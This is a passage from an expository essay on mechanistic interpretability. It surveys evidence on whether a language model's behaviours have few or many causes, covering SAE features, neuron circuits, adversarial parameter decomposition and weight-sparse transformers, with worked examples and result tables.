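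Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives further evidence that it is hard to tell from descriptions of features which ones cause an answer. When a model answered a question about the colour of grass, two of the active features both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to affect colour codes in software. When the researchers suppressed it and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

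The researchers then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored the rankings from 0, if the right feature came first, to 1, if it came last. Guessing would average 0.5. With the usual descriptions, which list the texts that activate a feature and the words it promotes, the score was 0.446, only slightly better than guessing. Adding the later features that each one affects, ranked using virtual weights, improved the score to 0.355. The groups were deliberately difficult, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

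### Absent features and split features

A researcher may find no feature with a large effect on a behaviour for one of two reasons. The dictionary may have no feature for the cause, which is then left in the reconstruction error. Or the dictionary may divide the cause among many features with small effects, which makes it look more dispersed than it would with a better choice of units.

Ameisen and colleagues found a clear case of splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" was active in only some contexts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the number of absent features but make splitting worse. Training a larger dictionary may by itself lead researchers who count features to conclude that a behaviour has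 more causes.

Researchers often deal with splitting by grouping features that play the same role. In one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues treated three features for the word "Digital" as one unit because only the word's first letter mattered. Grouping shortens the catalogue without reducing its coverage, but the groups depend on the researcher's judgement and on the prompt. The features themselves are not unique either. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values learn substantially different features.

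Joint ablation can distinguish the two problems. If the cause is split, ablating all the relevant features together should have a large effect, even though ablating each one alone has little. If the cause is absent, the behavior should remain until the experimenter also changes the reconstruction error. In the disguised request for malicious software, almost everything on the disguised words was reconstruction error, so no grouping of the existing features could have recovered the explanation. For "during", the features were already in the dictionary, and adding more would probably have divided the cause further.

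## Do other ways of dividing a network give fewer causes?

A behaviour may seem to have many causes only because researchers have divided the network into the wrong parts. Turner and colleagues suspect this is true of their virtual weights, a great many of which still help the model after pruning. If the causes look spread out only because of how the network was divided, a better division should reveal few causes.

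### One effect in two bases

A basis is a set of directions that can be scaled and added to make any activation vector. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $h = (2, 1)$, and later layers compute two outputs from them:

$$y = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2, \qquad z = h_1.$$

Both outputs equal 2. The neurons form one basis for this layer, and the perpendicular directions $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$ form another, in which $h = 2u - v$. Ablating a neuron sets its activation to zero, and ablating a direction removes its term from this sum.

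| Output | Ablate neuron 1 | Ablate neuron 2 | Ablate $u$ | Ablate $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| $z$ | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the neuron basis, $y$ has two causes of similar size and a participation ratio of 1.92, but in the other basis it has only one cause. The reverse is true for $z$. The network, input and outputs are the same in both bases, so the difference in dispersal comes only from the choice of basis.

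This makes it easy to find a short list of causes for one behaviour. A researcher can always choose the direction that a linear output depends on, which is $u$ for $y$, and that direction accounts for the whole effect. The tilted directions $(0, 1.25)$ and $(1, -0.75)$ give $y$ and $z$ one cause each, but a third output such as $y + z$ would then depend on both. A choice of parts is more convincing if it gives short lists for many behaviours and each part is simple.

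This linear example leaves out the nonlinear function that an MLP block applies to each neuron separately. Because of that function, rotating the neuron directions would change what the block computes, so researchers call the neurons a privileged basis.

### Circuits of MLP neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and feature dictionaries used the wrong values for the neurons. Those comparisons used the MLP block's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead.

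They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence templates, they scored the components on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then used mean ablation on 40 new pairs to test each circuit's faithfulness and the effect of removing the whole circuit.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. Circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits, but switching to RelP closed that gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron once for each token position where it matters. The SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error as a component, while neurons have no such error.

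Some of the dispersal in earlier results therefore came from the units and the scoring method. But a short list of neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues selected connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of 80%. The count of 200 also leaves out attention heads. The fixed templates may explain why one list works for every sentence, since Li and Subramani found that few neurons recurred across examples of their tasks.

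Arora and colleagues then studied a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons passed a cut-off of 0.5% of the total logit of the five likeliest next tokens. From these, they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top prediction. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

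One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. In most of them, setting its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the answer from the capital to the state. This is strong evidence that individual neurons can matter for a recognisable step. The experiment does not measure coverage, because the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of those that passed the cut-off, and it did not test whether the model could answer using only those 23. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

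### Starting a task with a few neurons

A small set of neurons can also make a model perform a task that it otherwise wouldn't. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as one of the numbers that attention heads produce before the output matrix mixes them. Their tasks included translating a word into French and naming a country's capital. A model given only the word or the country usually doesn't perform the task, but ten worked examples in the prompt make the task clear.

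For each neuron, they measured how much the ten examples change its activation on average. They estimated the effect of adding this change to a prompt without examples, and kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusted which neurons to change and by how much.

In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, changing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, raised average accuracy to between 86% and 98%, depending on the model and the type of task. Without the change, accuracy was between 1% and 28%. For many tasks, changing 4 to 32 neurons was enough.

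Without the repeated adjustment, 64 neurons achieved only 53% to 74%, because the neurons' effects were neither linear nor independent. Ernst and colleagues examined the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects on translation into French in Llama 3.2 3B. Some of these neurons lowered the correct word's logit when changed alone. The logit did not change in proportion to the size of the change to a neuron, and pairs of neurons from different layers worked best when the two changes had different strengths. Ranking neurons by estimated effect would therefore misplace some of them, and using the same strength for all of them would work less well.

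These neurons are enough to start the task, but the rest of the network still runs and presumably does most of the translating. The method also sets the neurons' strengths freely, so they may not behave as they do when the model sees worked examples. The set isn't unique. Ernst and colleagues got good results from a single layer with 64 or more neurons, while smaller sets worked much better when spread across layers. The experiment therefore shows how few neurons can control a behaviour, but not how many normally cause it.

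### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), developed mainly at Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

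Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one subcomponent. Given an input $x$, it multiplies $u_c$ by the amount of direction $v_c$ in $x$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that overlap. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce, so the subcomponents and $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original weights.

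Training works as follows:

1. A second network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ at each token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it should be possible to ablate it wholly or partly without changing the output. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
2. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)r_c$, where $r_c$ is between 0 and 1. If $g_c = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g_c = 0$, it can take any value from 0 to 1.
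3. The method draws some values of $r_c$ at random. It chooses others by gradient ascent to make the output as different from the original model's as possible. This is the adversarial part.
4. The method adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to keep the output close to the original in both cases. It also penalises high importance values, subcomponents that are important on many tokens, and a large remainder.

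The adversarial masks can expose causes that cancel each other out. Suppose two subcomponents with an importance of 0 add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that ablates everything not on the list of important subcomponents would miss them. An adversarial mask can ablate just one, which changes the logit by 5, so the method has to mark both as important or find a different division.

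### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention layers and MLP blocks, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at each token position.

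The next table shows the loss on new text with different parts left in place, always without the remainder. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
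| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the 205 subcomponents thus raises the loss by 0.23 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a loss of 10.83 nats, so the subcomponents preserve about 97% of the model's improvement over guessing. But the original model reached the same loss after 12% of its training. The training comparison is a better guide to how much of the model's ability is missing.

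The results were much worse under strong adversarial ablation. The adversary had to use the same value of $r_c$ for a subcomponent across a batch of 128 texts, so it could not tailor the values to each text. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gave a divergence of 67. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore ruin the output.

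### Why the remainder and the adversary matter for coverage

Unlike an attribution graph, VPD has no error nodes to fill the gaps in its list of causes. Every decomposed weight belongs to a subcomponent or to the remainder, and the test removes whatever the list leaves out, so missing causes appear as errors in the output.

Dropping the remainder raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, while dropping the subcomponents with zero importance raises it by another 0.22 nats. Nearly all of the shortfall on ordinary text therefore comes from subcomponents that are in the decomposition but were given zero importance for that token.

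One prompt shows how much the length of the list depends on the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that would predict "her", first by removing everything else, and then by ablating it randomly and adversarially. The last three columns give the probability of "her" under each kind of ablation.

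| Search | Subcomponents | Others removed | Others randomly ablated | Others adversarially ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple removal | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. Together, the six give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, because they leave out parts that favour other words. Even the list of 150 is incomplete, since an adversary with only four steps of optimisation lowered the probability to 0.443.

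A second prompt shows that simple removal can hide necessary parts. The model must close the bracket in "<u,v>" and gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. When the researchers ablated five subcomponents of the second attention layer in the full model, this fell to 0.015. When they first removed everything outside a list of 158 subcomponents and then ablated the same five from the list, the probability stayed at about 1. Under the usual faithfulness test, these five would count as unnecessary.

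It is unclear how strong the adversary should be. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a strong enough adversary can combine tiny effects from unused parts until they change the output, even if the list is a good description. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform, but have no exact threshold. The size of a complete list therefore depends partly on the adversary's strength, which nobody has yet justified precisely.

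### Comparison with transcoders and attention heads

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders trained on the same model. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units, whether they counted subcomponents, adjusted for differences between the methods, or counted active parameters. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the final output, while transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer. When the training objectives were matched, VPD's advantage disappeared, although VPD did better on objectives it had not trained on.

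The results on splitting are more relevant to counting causes. As the number of available subcomponents rose from half to four times that of the main decomposition, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A count of subcomponents therefore seems to depend less on how many the researcher allows than a count of transcoder features does.

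VPD can also combine effects that look dispersed across attention heads. In the second layer, most of the subcomponents that determine attention had weights in all six heads. One pair of subcomponents makes several heads attend to recent tokens, so counting subcomponents instead of heads gives fewer causes of this behaviour.

An explanation with fewer causes is not necessarily simpler, though. Each subcomponent of an MLP matrix contains 3,840 numbers. Fairly few subcomponents matter for a given token, but nobody has a short description of how to choose them. The network used to select them has about 540 million parameters (calculated from its published dimensions), eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

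### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network so that it is easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, the network cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons.

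They tested 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and channels (individual entries in the residual stream or an attention head), that could do the task with everything else mean-ablated. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary (dense) model with a similar loss on the training text. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

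The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The four main parts of this mechanism have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

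Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than a high score on the inputs used to find it.

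*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other work.

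### Small circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main result in two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, this was true of only two of the three sparse models, and the difference was smaller. Drori then found four signs that the search can produce circuits that work differently from the model:

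- **A nonsense task:** The search found a circuit of about 30 components that continued "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about a girl with "when". The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10.
- **Missing attention:** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token, and succeeds only because the remaining components respond to little except names.
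- **Changed roles:** One component responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.
- **Different answers on new prompts:** The circuits often failed on a kind of prompt that the search had not used.

For the last test, the model had to continue sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The search used only prompts with one male and one female name, where a circuit can get the right answer by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model was right on 81% of these prompts, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule and were almost always wrong on the same-gender prompts.

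The normalisation effect that Rushing and Nanda measured also makes the circuits look smaller than they should. Even when many components each add a little to the right answer, a few of them can produce a confident answer alone because normalisation enlarges their output. When Drori fixed the normalisation factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to the new prompts in one model but worse in another.

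Drori mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation Gao and colleagues used, but accepts that mean ablation may be more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for the simple pronoun task needed about 100 components. Drori's criticism applies to the search method, not to training with sparse weights. The criticism also doesn't refute the quotation-mark circuit, which Gao and colleagues checked by hand with activation patching.

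A commenter on the post who works on parameter decomposition suspects that recent work on neuron circuits has a similar problem, but hasn't checked. Arora and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it ranks neurons by attribution and doesn't optimise the circuit to give the right answer. Testing their 200 neurons with adversarial ablations would show whether their circuit has it.

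### What sparse networks can tell us about ordinary ones

A sparse network that does a task proves that few components are enough, but not that a dense network also uses few, because the sparse network's training penalised solutions that used more.

To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single, translated the change through a bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but each test changes only one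 point in the computation. The dense model could still compute and use that information through many more components.

How widely causes are spread depends on the network as well as on the parts it is divided into. Gao and colleagues used the same kinds of units, the same search and the same tasks for both models, and found a sixteenfold difference in circuit size. Even if the search makes all circuits too small, it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the choice of parts.

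### Few causes or no short complete list

Dividing the same network into different units sometimes shortens the list of causes, and this is the strongest argument for looking for better parts. Neuron activations shortened the list for subject–verb agreement, and subcomponents that cross attention heads shortened it for attention to recent tokens. VPD is also the first decomposition of its kind for a full language model, so later versions may need fewer parts.

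However, lists tend to grow when the tests become stricter. The princess example went from 6 subcomponents to 150, and fixing the normalisation factors enlarged Drori's circuits. A list can also be short because it misdescribes the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can replace a multi-step mechanism with a sum of one-step mechanisms that gives the same answers. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

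The two possibilities are partly compatible, because a few well-chosen parts may account for most of a behaviour while the rest depends on many small contributions that no change of basis removes. Current evidence fits this better than a short complete list, but most of it comes from small models and simple prompts. A more direct test would apply the same decomposition to models of increasing size and measure how many parts each prediction needs to keep the output error below a fixed limit, against an adversary of fixed strength. The search for better parts would gain support if better methods kept lowering that number, but if it levelled off at hundreds or thousands, the behaviour would probably have no short complete list.
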